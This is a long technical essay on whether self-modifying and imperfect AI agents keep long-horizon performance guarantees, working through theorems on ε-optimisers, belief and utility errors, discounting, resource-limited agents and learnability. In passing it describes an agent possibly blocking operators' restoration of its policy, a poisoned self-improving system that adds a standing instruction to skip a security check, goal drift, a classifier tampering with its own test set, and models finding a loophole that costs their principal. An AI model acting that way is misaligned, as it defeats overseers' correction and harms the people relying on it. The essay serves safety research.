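Theorem 7 limits the average loss over histories but can't limit the loss on each one. Suppose the first observation is α with probability ε(1−γ) and β otherwise. After either observation, the agent earns 1 at every later step if its next action is a, and 0 at every later step if it is b. The agent names a successor that takes action a after β but b after α.

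With the usual numbers, α has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If it occurs, the agent loses everything from the second step on, which is worth 99 at the first step. The expected loss is 99/10,000 = 0.0099, so the agent is still an ε-optimiser. Making ε smaller only makes α rarer, and the loss when α occurs stays the same. (The paper's text swaps α and β. An agent that failed after the common observation would lose almost 99 on average and would be nowhere near ε-optimal.)

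Here the disaster can happen at the second step, but it lowers expected utility only slightly when judged in advance because it is unlikely, rather than because it is far in the future, as in the chain of policies.

### When does the agent have to be nearly optimal?

Tětek and colleagues conclude that ε-optimisers that rewrite themselves can lose exponentially more than ones that don't. Whether this is right depends on when an agent must be within ε of the best. The comparisons below are not in their paper but use only its definitions.

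Theorem 7 requires near-optimality only at the start, so an agent that never rewrites itself can meet the requirement and fail just as badly as one that does. Policies may depend on the whole history, so a fixed policy can count steps, taking action 1 for the first 917 and action 0 afterwards. Its losses match those in the table. In a later theorem comparing the two kinds of agent, Tětek and colleagues assume that a non-modifying agent's guarantee stays the same over time. This requires the agent to be ε-optimal at every history, as their informal description of an ε-optimiser says.

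π₁ from the chain meets this stricter standard. It starts the countdown from the beginning whenever it takes charge, so it loses 0.0099 whatever has happened before, and is therefore within ε of the best at every history. A fixed policy that meets the standard stays in charge and never stands to lose more than 0.01. But π₁ hands over to π₂, which stands to lose 0.01004 and just misses the standard, and π₂ hands over to a slightly worse policy. Self-modification therefore does make a difference. If designers could test the first policy in every possible situation, they would have a permanent guarantee for a fixed agent, but only the bound of Theorem 7 for a self-modifying one.

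The guarantee holds again if every policy must be within ε of the best when it acts. The loss then never exceeds ε, whether or not the agent rewrites itself. But this requirement applies to all the successors, and the near-optimality of π₁ doesn't ensure that they meet it.

### Taking away the discount factor

In slides on their paper, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask for alternatives. They propose studying a finite run without discounting, and the proof of Theorem 7 already gives a bound for this case. If every step of a 1,000-step run has the same weight, a loss of δ from step t on also counts as δ at the start. An agent that is within ε of the best at the start therefore loses at most ε on average from any later step on, and this bound does not grow with t as it does under exponential discounting.

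This makes the standard much harder to meet at the start. The largest attainable value is now 1,000, and an agent with ε = 0.01 has to plan step 1,000 as carefully as step 1. If designers settle for ε = 10, or 1% of the maximum, the agent may waste the last ten steps. Rare disasters also remain possible. If an agent loses the other 999 steps after a first observation that has a probability of 1 in 100,000, its expected loss is just under 0.01, which ε = 0.01 still allows.

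### Errors that add up

Theorem 7 is about an agent whose first policy takes all its successors into account. An agent might instead judge each rewrite on its own, as if the next version were permanent. If each successor, judged this way, can be worse than its predecessor by up to ε, the loss after n rewrites can reach n·ε.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this means each version can earn 0.0001 less per step than the one before. At that rate, the agent earns 0.9 per step after 1,000 rewrites and nothing after 10,000. The decline is linear and much slower than the worst case of Theorem 7, but neither accuracy at the start nor the absence of discounting prevents it. Foresight would prevent it, because the total loss, discounted to the first step, is 0.99, or 99 times ε. An agent that foresaw this loss and stayed within ε of the optimum would have to choose differently.

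*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes such a mechanism in AI systems that update themselves. A system writes an inaccurate summary of its experience and builds a reusable skill from that summary. The skill's apparent success then reinforces the mistake.

Rewrites can also go wrong by chance. Suppose each step carries an independent 0.1% risk of an irreversible bad rewrite. The share of agents still intact after 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 10,000 steps it is about 1 in 22,000. With any constant risk above zero, this share approaches zero as the number of steps grows. An agent has a chance of staying intact indefinitely only if the risk falls fast enough that its sum over all steps is finite.

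A constant risk is still far less harmful than the worst case for the same ε. If a failed agent earns nothing, a risk of 0.1% per step lowers the expected value at the start by 9, so this agent is not a 0.01-optimiser. To be one, it would need a risk of about one in a million per step, and half of such agents would still be intact after 686,000 steps. The countdown chain fails after 917 steps because its whole allowed error comes from a single failure, delayed just long enough to keep the loss within ε.

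Self-modifying programs based on language models do make bad rewrites. *Gödel Agent* (2024) reports 100 trials in which such a program rewrote itself to get better at mathematical word problems. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of the trials, and 14% ended with a worse policy than they started with. The program usually recovered by changing direction or going back to an earlier version, so the assumption of irreversible damage was usually false in these trials. The trials measured skill at a task, so they don't show whether the program's goals drifted.

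Some damage outlasts later updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that edits both a working agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. Tampered training tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on untampered tasks. Because an outside party caused this error, the experiment provides little evidence of how often such errors arise on their own.

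### Unlimited rewriting and no outside correction

Tětek and colleagues adopt the assumption of unlimited self-modification. They defend it partly by arguing that an agent in a complex environment might, given enough time, use a limited ability to modify itself to gain an almost unlimited one. It might also modify itself indirectly, by manipulating its operator, exploiting its own bugs or influencing the development of a later AI. However, their model treats the agent as separate from its environment, and they admit that without this separation it isn't clear what counts as self-modification.

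It is also unclear how much the result depends on the fixed ceiling on errors. Tětek and colleagues expect exponential divergence in many realistic models too, but they call this an intuition that needs verification.

The most consequential assumption is that no human operator can correct the agent. A second inequality in Theorem 7 shows that restoring π₁ wherever it would be an ε-optimiser loses at most ε compared with leaving the current policy alone, and may gain far more. In the countdown chain, an operator who restored π₁ every 900 steps would get perfect behaviour forever.

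A short argument, not in the paper, shows that regular restoration limits the loss beyond this one example. Suppose π₁ is an ε-optimiser at every history, and operators restore it every k steps without the agent being able to interfere. Let L be the largest possible loss just after a restoration. The agent's choices over the next k steps lose at most ε, and any loss after the next restoration is weighted by γᵏ. So L ≤ ε + γᵏ·L, which gives L ≤ ε/(1−γᵏ). Between restorations the loss can grow as in Theorem 7, to at most L/γʲ on average after j steps. The highest of these bounds is smallest when k is one half-life. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, restoring π₁ every 69 steps keeps the average loss below 0.04 for as long as the agent runs.

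This provides a long-horizon guarantee for an agent that would otherwise have none, but the operators throw away good rewrites together with bad ones. The guarantee also requires that the agent can't block the restoration, and an agent with unlimited means of self-modification might be able to. Tětek and colleagues say their paper can be read as an argument for more research on corrigibility.

A less wasteful approach is to intervene only when something looks wrong. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring how far a self-improving system has drifted in each cycle, with thresholds learned from earlier measurements and safeguards against a return to hazardous behaviour. In the countdown chain, a monitor that measures only behaviour would give no warning before the failure, since policies 1 to 917 all act alike. But if it detected the failure at step 918 and restored π₁, only one step would be lost.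 Detection after the fact is enough when the damage is reversible, but it comes too late in the example with the rare observation, where one wrong action ends all future utility.

### Would an agent that knew its own error stop rewriting itself?

Tětek and colleagues leave this question open. Their agent does not explicitly know ε. They point out that knowing it might not help in their model, although they find it intuitive that it would, because the agent makes the same errors when it reasons about its own errors. They suggest studying agents that can reason more precisely about their own limits than about the rest of the world, and ask whether these agents would be more reluctant to modify themselves.

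An agent that knew precisely how large its errors could be could use a simple rule to avoid switching to a worse policy. Suppose it estimates the value of keeping its current policy and of switching to another, and knows that each estimate is off by at most 0.01. If it switches only when the estimated gain is more than 0.02, it never accepts a worse policy, though it may pass up real gains of up to 0.04. The rule requires an accurate error bound, so an agent that thinks its estimates are twice as accurate as they are could still accept a worse policy.

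Refusing every rewrite does not always solve the problem either. An agent may be within ε of the best because it expects to hand over to a better successor, and it would do worse if it kept its present policy.

To know its error, an agent must be able to reason reliably about versions of itself that may be more intelligent than it is. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares treat such reasoning as one part of the problem of keeping self-improving agents aligned with human interests.

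### Do imperfect agents become more rational?

An agent that can rewrite itself could remove its own errors, which is one reason to expect better than Theorem 7 allows. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger (2019) calls this idea the convergent rationality thesis. Under this thesis, an imperfect agent tends to become more rational, given enough capacity and pressure to perform. Krueger reads Omohundro as arguing for it, but thinks the argument assumes an agent that is already fairly rational.

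A reply to Krueger's post gives a simple case in favour. An agent is rational except that its designers have hard-coded into it the belief that 51 is prime. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to hard-code the belief again, since it expects any competent reasoner to conclude that 51 is prime. The successor can then discover that 51 is 3 × 17.

Krueger himself suspects that the strong form of the thesis is wrong. If an image classifier were a fully rational maximiser of its accuracy on a test set, it would tamper with the set so that it held only one kind of image. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't look for such solutions even when they have the opportunity. He regards rationality as largely a design choice, because designers can make an agent short-sighted or give it a flawed model of the world.

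He guesses that imperfect agents sometimes try to become more rational, but that self-improvement can't take them past certain limits, just as adding 1 again and again gives ever larger whole numbers but never an infinite one. But he allows that random changes and competition between systems might carry some of them past limits that no agent would cross by choice. He also warns that an agent may escape a built-in limit without rewriting itself. He recalls a learning agent without memory that came to store information in the state of its surroundings, though he couldn't trace the source of this example.

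The benefit of convergence would depend on its speed. Suppose each successor may be slightly worse than the last, but the error at each rewrite is 10% smaller than at the one before. Starting from 0.01, the errors add up to at most 0.1, however many rewrites follow. If the error is instead 0.01 divided by the number of rewrites so far (0.01, then 0.01/2, then 0.01/3), the possible loss has no limit, though it is only 0.14 after a million rewrites. Neither side of the debate estimates this rate.

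Becoming more rational also doesn't restore a goal that the agent has already lost, so it helps only if it happens before the goal drifts. Suppose a careless rewrite changes the agent's utility function, and the agent then improves its reasoning until it is a perfect maximiser. It will now protect the changed utility function for the same reasons it would have protected the original. According to another reply to Krueger's post, there may be no systematic force on an AI's goals. On this view, the goals change at random, if they change at all, and the safest system is one that starts with good goals and keeps them.

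### Exploitation as a pressure towards rationality

The best-known argument for convergence is that agents with inconsistent preferences can be led into sure losses. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. After these trades, which philosophers call a money pump, it has the same apple and three pence less. An agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) behaves as if it maximised expected utility. So if breaking any of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss, and highly capable AI systems avoid sure losses, then such systems will behave like expected utility maximisers.

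In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects each step. Nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of some outcome, but that is not a sure loss. Bales also doubts that capable systems will make themselves immune to the money pumps that do exist, because immunity has fewer benefits and more drawbacks than it seems.

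Consistency is less valuable because an inconsistency does harm only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. A determined adversary can also cheat a perfectly consistent agent with false information, or use force. Bales notes that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences like the fruit trader's, yet boards survive in fiercely competitive markets.

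Immunity to exploitation has greater drawbacks than it seems, because consistency takes a lot of computation and the effort could go into other abilities. Another drawback arises when an inconsistent agent shapes its own successor. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to get A rather than C, though its maker considers A worse. An agent with cyclic preferences therefore has a reason not to repair them. Bales says in a note that he is unsure whether AI systems would modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

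He does accept the weaker claim that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving like maximisers, especially in situations that they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is some evidence that ε will be small in everyday use, but the danger in Theorem 7 lies outside everyday use. The agent in the rare-observation example goes wrong once in 10,000 runs, and the countdown chain goes wrong only after 917 perfect steps, so pressure that acts on common and early failures would not correct either.

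Consistency also doesn't show whose purposes an agent serves. Bales points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns a positive number to exactly the actions the agent takes and zero to everything else. By that standard the countdown chain is perfectly consistent, because it maximises a utility function that rewards action 1 for 917 steps and action 0 ever after, and no money pump could exploit it.

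## Perfect planners with wrong utilities, wrong beliefs or too short a horizon

An agent that chooses perfectly can still serve its designers badly if its utility function is slightly off, it mispredicts the results of its actions, or it discounts the future too heavily. Tětek and colleagues prove in the second half of their paper that the possible loss from these faults does not grow over time, even if the agent can rewrite itself, although it can be very large from the first step.

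### Why the loss doesn't grow

The main tool is their Lemma 8. At some history, let V(π) be the value that the agent calculates for a policy π, and V*(π) the value according to correct knowledge. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, whatever the policy and the history. If π is the policy the agent follows and π* is the truly best one, then

V*(π) ≥ V(π) − ε ≥ V(π*) − ε ≥ V*(π*) − 2ε.

The outer inequalities use the bound on the error in the agent's estimates, and the middle one holds because a perfect maximiser follows the policy it rates highest. So the agent is a 2ε-optimiser when judged by correct knowledge. The factor of 2 arises because the agent can underrate the best policy and overrate a worse one. If two policies are truly worth 50 and 48 and each estimate can be off by 1, the agent may rate both at 49 and follow the worse one.

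This argument doesn't depend on time. A perfect maximiser hands over only to successors that do equally well by its own estimates, so the same inequalities hold for every successor. Agents that choose imperfectly have no such guarantee, which is why the bound in Theorem 7 grows.

The argument, like Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 16, can fail if the agent assigns zero probability to a possible observation. An absolute belief error of ε allows this when the observation's true probability is at most ε.

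### A utility function that is slightly wrong

If the agent has a utility error of ε, the discounted errors over an endless run add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). By Lemma 8, the agent loses at most twice this sum, or 2ε/(1−γ), which is Theorem 9. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 out of a largest attainable value of 100. The bound is a 2ε share of that value for any discount factor.

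Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can lose this much. In their example, the agent has one possible observation and two actions, truly worth 1 and 0.98 per step. It rates both at 0.99, so it may take the worse action forever and earn 98 instead of 100. The example doesn't depend much on the tie. If the worse action were truly worth 0.9801, an agent with the same maximum error could strictly prefer it.

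Random errors don't cancel out over a long run, because the agent is more likely to take an action when the error raises that action's rating. In Theorem 10, the error at each history is +ε or −ε with equal probability, except that ratings must stay between 0 and 1. The action worth 1 then gets a rating of 1 or 0.99, and the action worth 0.98 gets 0.97 or 0.99. A quarter of the time both get 0.99, and an agent that settles such ties in favour of the worse action loses 0.02. Its average loss is 0.005 per step, or 0.5 out of 100, which is a quarter of the worst case. Settling ties by a coin flip would halve this loss.

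Theorem 9 requires the ceiling to hold everywhere, so we can conclude little from it about a goal that is right in almost every state but badly wrong in a few.

### Beliefs that are slightly wrong

Errors in belief do more damage, because one mistaken prediction can change the agent's situation at every later step.

If the agent has an absolute belief error of ε, it is possible to draw an observation from the agent's belief and one from the correct belief jointly, so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε. Repeating this for t steps gives two histories that are still identical with probability at least (1−ε)ᵗ. If they have parted, utility at that step can differ by at most 1. The expected utility t steps ahead is therefore wrong by at most 1 − (1−ε)ᵗ. Weighting each step by γᵗ and adding them up, with the present as t = 0, gives a total error of at most

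1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε)).

Lemma 8 doubles this again, which gives Theorem 11. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99.5 out of 100, so it guarantees very little.

The true worst case is somewhat better. In Tětek and colleagues' construction, utility is 1 as long as every observation so far has been good, and 0 forever after the first bad one. Action 1 never produces a bad observation, and action 0 produces one with probability 2ε. The agent believes that both actions carry a risk of ε, so it may always take action 0. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, it then avoids a bad observation at each step with probability 0.98, and its expected value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or 33.6. An agent that always took action 1 would get 100, so misjudging each action's risk by one percentage point can lose the agent about two thirds of the achievable value.

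The table gives the losses for an error of ε = 0.01 as shares of the largest attainable value.

| Discount factor γ | Bound for utility error | Bound for belief error | Loss in the belief construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 17% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 99.5% | 66% |
| 0.999 | 2% | more than 100% | 95% |

The further ahead an agent plans, the more accurate its beliefs have to be. To limit the loss from belief error to 2% by Theorem 11, an agent needs ε of about 0.0001 if γ = 0.99 and about 0.00001 if γ = 0.999.

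Errors still cause large losses when they are random. Theorem 12 uses a similar environment in which action 0 carries a risk of ε and action 1 carries none, and the agent's estimates are randomly too high or too low. Tětek and colleagues show that the agent still takes action 0 in at least an eighth of its steps on average. With the usual numbers, its expected loss is at least 11 out of 100.

They claim almost the same results for relative error, but their construction doesn't satisfy the definition of relative error. After action 0, the true chance of a bad observation is about 2% and the agent believes it is about 1%, so its estimate is off by a factor of two when the definition allows only 1%. If each action instead carried a constant risk, and the agent's estimate of that risk had a relative error of at most 1%, the agent could lose only about 0.5 out of 100 in this environment. The same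 ε therefore gives a much stronger guarantee here when it bounds relative error than when it bounds absolute error.

### A constant gap can hide growing damage

The claim that losses don't grow depends on how one measures them. Tětek and colleagues compare the agent at each point with the best anyone could achieve from there. In the belief construction, nobody can achieve anything after the first bad observation, so the agent counts as perfect from then on.

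After 100 steps, only 13% of the agents that always take action 0 are still earning anything. Each of these stands to lose 66.4. The rest have ruined their surroundings and have nothing left to lose, so the average gap has fallen from 66.4 to 8.8. A bound on this gap at every step is formally a long-horizon guarantee, but it doesn't limit the irreversible damage the agent has already done. Designers would also have to compare the agent's whole run with the best possible run from the start.

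### Planning too short a way ahead

An agent may know the correct utilities and probabilities but use a discount factor γ below the correct one, γ*.

Tětek and colleagues set up an optimisation problem to find the most that such an agent can lose. Let Δ_t be the expected utility at step t under the truly best policy minus that under the agent's policy. Each Δ_t lies between −1 and 1. The agent prefers its own policy, so the sum of γ^(t−1)·Δ_t is at most zero. They maximise the true loss, which is the sum of γ*^(t−1)·Δ_t, subject to these constraints.

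The worst case puts all the agent's gains early and all its losses late. If some gain came after a loss, one could trade them in a way that left the impatient agent's total unchanged but increased the true loss, because correct discounting gives more weight to later steps. So the agent gains 1 at every step up to some point and loses 1 at every step after it. The switch comes at the agent's half-life k, where the two halves balance by its own discounting. The loss is then approximately

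(2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*).

Suppose the agent plans with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 when the correct one is γ* = 0.999. It can have full utility for 69 steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for 69 steps and full utility forever after. By its own discounting, these are worth 50.02 and 49.98, so it chooses the first by a narrow margin. By correct discounting, they are worth 67 and 933, so this choice loses about 867 out of a possible 1,000.

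The formula above corrects the approximation printed in the paper, which lacks a minus sign in its exponent and would give a loss of 1,143 when the maximum is 1,000. The corrected version agrees with the exact expression in Theorem 13.

As a share of the largest attainable value, the approximate loss depends only on the ratio of the two half-lives. In the example, the agent's half-life is a tenth of the correct one. If it were half the correct one, the agent could still lose 41%. To keep the possible loss to 2% when γ* = 0.999, the agent would need a half-life of about 673 steps, compared with the correct 693. A horizon of roughly the right length therefore does little to limit the worst-case loss.

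### Several faults at once

Theorem 14 covers an agent that has all these faults and also chooses imperfectly. The proof starts from an ideal agent and introduces the faults one at a time. Each fault adds at most its own bound to the loss, so the total loss is at most the sum of these bounds. Only the term for imperfect choice grows over time, and only if the agent can rewrite itself. If γ = γ* = 0.99 and every ε is 0.01, the sum is already 101.5 at the start, which is more than the agent could lose.

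The sum can fall when the agent plans less far ahead. Tětek and colleagues note that adjusting the discount factor sometimes improves the guarantee. For example, suppose γ* = 0.99 and the agent has a belief error of 0.01 but no other fault. If it plans with γ = 0.97 instead of 0.99, the bound for belief error falls from 99.5 to 16, while impatience adds 59, for a total of 75. An agent that predicts poorly may do better if it relies less on its predictions about the distant future.

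The theorem is flawed when the discount factors differ, because it measures the loss from impatience by γ* but all the other losses by γ. In the worst case for impatience, an additional loss falls near the agent's half-life, where correct discounting weights it almost twice as heavily as the agent does. For an agent that does not rewrite itself, doubling the terms for the other losses repairs the bound. In the example with γ = 0.97, this raises the total to about 92, still below 99.5.

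A more serious problem is that, for self-modifying agents, Theorem 7 bounds average loss under the agent's own beliefs, but Theorem 14 averages over what really happens. An example that is not from the paper shows why this matters. At every step, an agent with γ = 0.99 assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a certain observation. If the observation occurs, the agent switches to a successor that earns nothing, though a better policy could still earn the maximum. At the start, the agent expects to lose only 0.0099 from this, so it is a 0.01-optimiser.

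Now suppose the true probability is one in 10,000, a belief error of 0.0001. After 500 steps, 4.9% of these agents have switched and stand to lose all 100. The average loss is therefore at least 4.9, which exceeds the limit of 3.5 given by the sum in Theorem 14. The careless plan and the mistaken belief are each nearly harmless alone, but together they produce a loss that grows as more of the agents encounter the observation. So the loss from errors in belief is guaranteed to stay constant only if the agent chooses perfectly.

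### When the agent's problem ends before its principal's

An agent and its principal can have different horizons even without discounting. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that must stop when it runs out of money, trust or some other resource. The principal it acts for may have to live with the consequences after it stops.

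The agent has a budget b and at most T rounds. Each action leads to outcomes with known probabilities, and each outcome has a reward R that adds to the budget or reduces it. The agent stops if the budget reaches zero. It can't lose more than it has, so it counts each reward as the larger of R and −b. It plans perfectly to maximise the sum of these clipped rewards.

In one example, an AI assistant answers a person whose satisfaction is the budget. If satisfaction runs out, the person ends the conversation. The assistant has three possible answers:

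| Answer | Possible rewards | True average | Average as counted with b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

In the last round, the assistant gives the extreme answer whenever its budget is below 50. With a budget of 10, for example, it does so because it can lose only 10 from a reward of −100.

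The assistant has correct beliefs and assigns the correct utility to every outcome it survives. Theorem 9 doesn't help, because with a budget of 10, the utility the assistant assigns to the worst outcome is off by 90 on a scale from −100 to 10.

With more rounds to come, ruin also costs the agent its future rewards, and it may become too cautious instead. Let P be the probability that the agent survives to the end after a given action, and let ν be its average total reward if it survives. If it is ruined, it loses exactly its budget, so the action is worth

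P·ν − (1−P)·b.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues derive conditions for each kind of behaviour:

- With a large enough budget, the agent simply takes the action with the highest true average. A budget that exceeds the largest possible losses in all the remaining rounds combined is enough.
- With a small budget and many rounds left, it takes the action most likely to keep it going. It does so if that action's advantage in the chance of surviving the next round is at least (g + v_max − v_min)/v_max. Here g is the clipped reward it gives up for safety, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values that the remaining rounds can have for an agent that survives.
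- With a small budget and few rounds left, it takes the action with the best average gains and ignores how large the losses are. In the last round, it does so if that action's advantage in average gains is at least b.

Suppose playing safe means giving up 8 in immediate reward, and the future is worth between 650 and 700. An advantage of 8.3 percentage points in survival is enough to make the agent play safe. An advantage of only 0.8 points is enough if the future is worth between 6,950 and 7,000, so a long horizon makes a poor agent very cautious.

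These conditions are sufficient but can be far from necessary. In the assistant's last round, for example, the condition for gambling holds only for budgets up to 0.5, but the assistant gambles at every budget below 50.

A game with two coins shows what this costs the principal. The silver coin always pays 1 dollar, and the gold coin wins or loses 10 dollars with equal probability. With 1 dollar and three rounds to play, the agent begins with gold, because it can expect to finish with 6.88 dollars that way and 6.50 if it begins with silver. If the principal has to pay any debt in full, the plan that is best for the agent earns the principal 0.25 dollars on average, while three silver coins would earn 3. With ten rounds, the agent begins with silver, because it can expect to finish with 11 dollars that way and 10 if it begins with gold.

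Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave this game to five language models. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when they could think without a time limit and silver when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver. In the ten-round game, all five models chose silver. The test was small and the researchers claim no statistical significance, but it illustrates that an agent may need a lot of computation to find a loophole, so a more limited agent can be safer for its principal.

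### Closing the gap between agent and principal

A larger penalty for the bad outcome has no effect, because an assistant with a budget of 10 counts a reward of −1,000,000 as −10, just as it does −100. The principal has to make another action more attractive instead. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this is always possible if some action shares no possible outcomes with the action to be avoided. In the assistant's last round with b = 10, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral outcome makes asking for more detail the best choice. The bonus can depend on the budget, so it need not distort the assistant's behaviour when satisfaction is high.

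Without the option to ask for more detail, they see no way to guarantee that the assistant avoids the extreme answer. The moderate and extreme answers can both satisfy the person, but the extreme one does so more often, so a bonus for satisfaction favours it. A bonus of more than 20 for leaving the person dissatisfied would technically work, since only the moderate answer can do that, but few principals would want to reward dissatisfaction.

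The other remedy is to lengthen the agent's horizon, which also addresses the case where the principal cares about a longer future. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the extra rounds needed are roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the safer action's advantage in survival, so the horizon has to be much longer when two actions differ little in risk. In the policies they computed, the risky action disappears somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. Too long a horizon can make an agent with a low budget more cautious than its principal wants, so the principal would have to tune the horizon.

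The model has a single resource and assumes the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly. An agent that also misjudged its risk of ruin would have both this problem and the one in Theorem 11, and neither paper analyses that case.

### Steady errors and sudden failures

The constructions for faulty utilities and beliefs repeat the same small error at every step, which may not be how real agents fail. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on language-model agents that carry out long tasks. The earlier example of irreversible rewrites assumed a constant, independent risk of error at each step, which the survey calls a useful starting point but not an established law. Coding agents show warning signs before they fail, and their failures cluster at particular stages of a task. In a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most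 runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's working memory was. The survey finds no general theory that predicts them, and only 103 of its papers are on theory or safety. An upper bound on such an agent's error per step would have to cover the runs that collapse, so it would be far higher than the error in a typical run.

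## Agents that improve themselves on limited data

An agent that changes itself usually has to judge each change by trying it on a limited number of examples. When a coding agent edits its own program until all its tests pass, the results don't show how the new version will do on other inputs. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, work out when what such an agent learns from data is still reliable.

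### When a class of predictors is learnable

The agent learns to predict labels from examples, each an input with its correct label, drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. A predictor assigns a label to every input. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example, and its sample error is the share of the available examples it mislabels. The agent picks its predictor from a set called the hypothesis class.

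A class of predictors is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if there is a learning method such that, for every ε and δ, some number m of examples is enough to give the method a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a predictor whose true error is within ε of the best in the class. The same m must work for every distribution, and so must any larger number of examples. Here ε refers to prediction error, whereas in "ε-optimiser" it refers to lost value.

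Whether this is possible depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its predictors can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that label a number x "yes" when it is at least k has VC dimension 1. Moving k can give any one input either label, but no rule in the class labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". If a class can label arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way, its VC dimension is infinite.

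A classical theorem shows that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Learning a class with VC dimension K takes at most roughly a constant times (K + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 1,300 times the constant if K = 10 and 10,300 times if K = 100.

### Five kinds of self-change

The classical theorem assumes the class stays the same. Wang and colleagues let the agent change five parts of itself, using a coding agent built on a language model as an example.

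| Kind of change | What the agent alters | Example for a coding agent | Effect on the available predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it searches for a predictor | Testing and repairing its first attempt | None, if the class stays fixed |
| Representational | Which predictors it can express | Adding code templates or a memory | Can enlarge the class |
| Architectural | How information flows between its parts | Adding a planner or a verifier | Can enlarge the class |
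| Substrate | The machine and memory it runs on | Moving to a different sandbox | Depends on what the machine can compute |
| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves changes | Changing which edits it tries | Determines which classes it reaches |

The agent changes itself if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility on the evidence it has. Like a Gödel machine, it needs a proof before it acts, but the proof only has to cover immediate utility. The utility can reward accuracy, speed or anything else the agent can calculate, and it doesn't have to match the true error.

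Wang and colleagues use the term "policy-reachable envelope" for the union of all the classes of predictors that the agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. This envelope can be much larger than the class the agent starts with, but much smaller than the set of all programs the agent could run if it accepted every change.

### A polynomial that keeps growing

In one example, inputs are numbers between −1 and 1 and labels are +1 or −1. The agent predicts labels using the sign of a polynomial of degree at most d. The class of these predictors has VC dimension d + 1, because such a polynomial can fit any labels on d + 1 distinct inputs, but it crosses zero at most d times and so can't give alternating labels to d + 2 inputs. The agent may switch between training methods, which doesn't change the class, and it raises d by one whenever doing so increases its utility.

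Suppose the agent fits a polynomial to 20 examples whose labels came from coin flips, and its utility falls as the average squared difference between the polynomial's value and the label grows. The best constant has an average squared difference of 0.95. Each added degree lowers this by 0.05 on average, and at degree 19 the polynomial fits all 20 labels exactly. The agent's utility is then at its maximum, but its true error is still 50%.

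Nothing could have predicted the coin flips, so the only harm there is that the agent misjudges its own ability. It can also fail when there is something to learn. Suppose the inputs are drawn from 2,000 equally likely points, each with a fixed label, and the agent gets 1,000 examples. Some polynomial of degree 1,999 labels every point correctly. But the agent has seen at most half of the points, and if the labels follow no pattern, it can only guess the rest. Averaged over all ways of labelling the points, its error is at least 25%. The same bound holds for a million examples and two million points, so no number of examples is enough for every distribution unless the degree is capped.

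### The boundary between learnable and unlearnable

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues generalises this by showing that the predictors the agent can reach are PAC learnable, whatever the distribution, if and only if the whole pool has finite VC dimension. If it does, the classical bound applies to all the reachable predictors at once. When the dimension is infinite, an argument like the one with 2,000 points shows that no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

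The limit on VC dimension has to apply to the whole pool of predictors the agent can reach, not just to each class. Suppose the class used by each version of the agent contains just one polynomial. Each class then has a VC dimension of 0, because a single predictor can't label any input in two ways. But if the agent can reach every polynomial through successive changes, the pool has infinite VC dimension.

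A better training method can't restore the guarantee, because the classical limit covers all methods. Too much training can also cause trouble in a fixed class. For methods similar to gradient descent, Wang and colleagues bound the expected excess of true over sample error by

2LG·M·exp(βM)/m,

where M, the "step mass", is the sum of the sizes of all training steps, and L, G and β describe how steep and curved the loss is. If these three constants equal 1 and m = 10,000, the bound is 0.0005 for M = 1 and 0.15 for M = 5. For M = 10 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The proof requires a schedule of steps that doesn't depend on the training examples, so it excludes agents that adjust their training to how well it is going.

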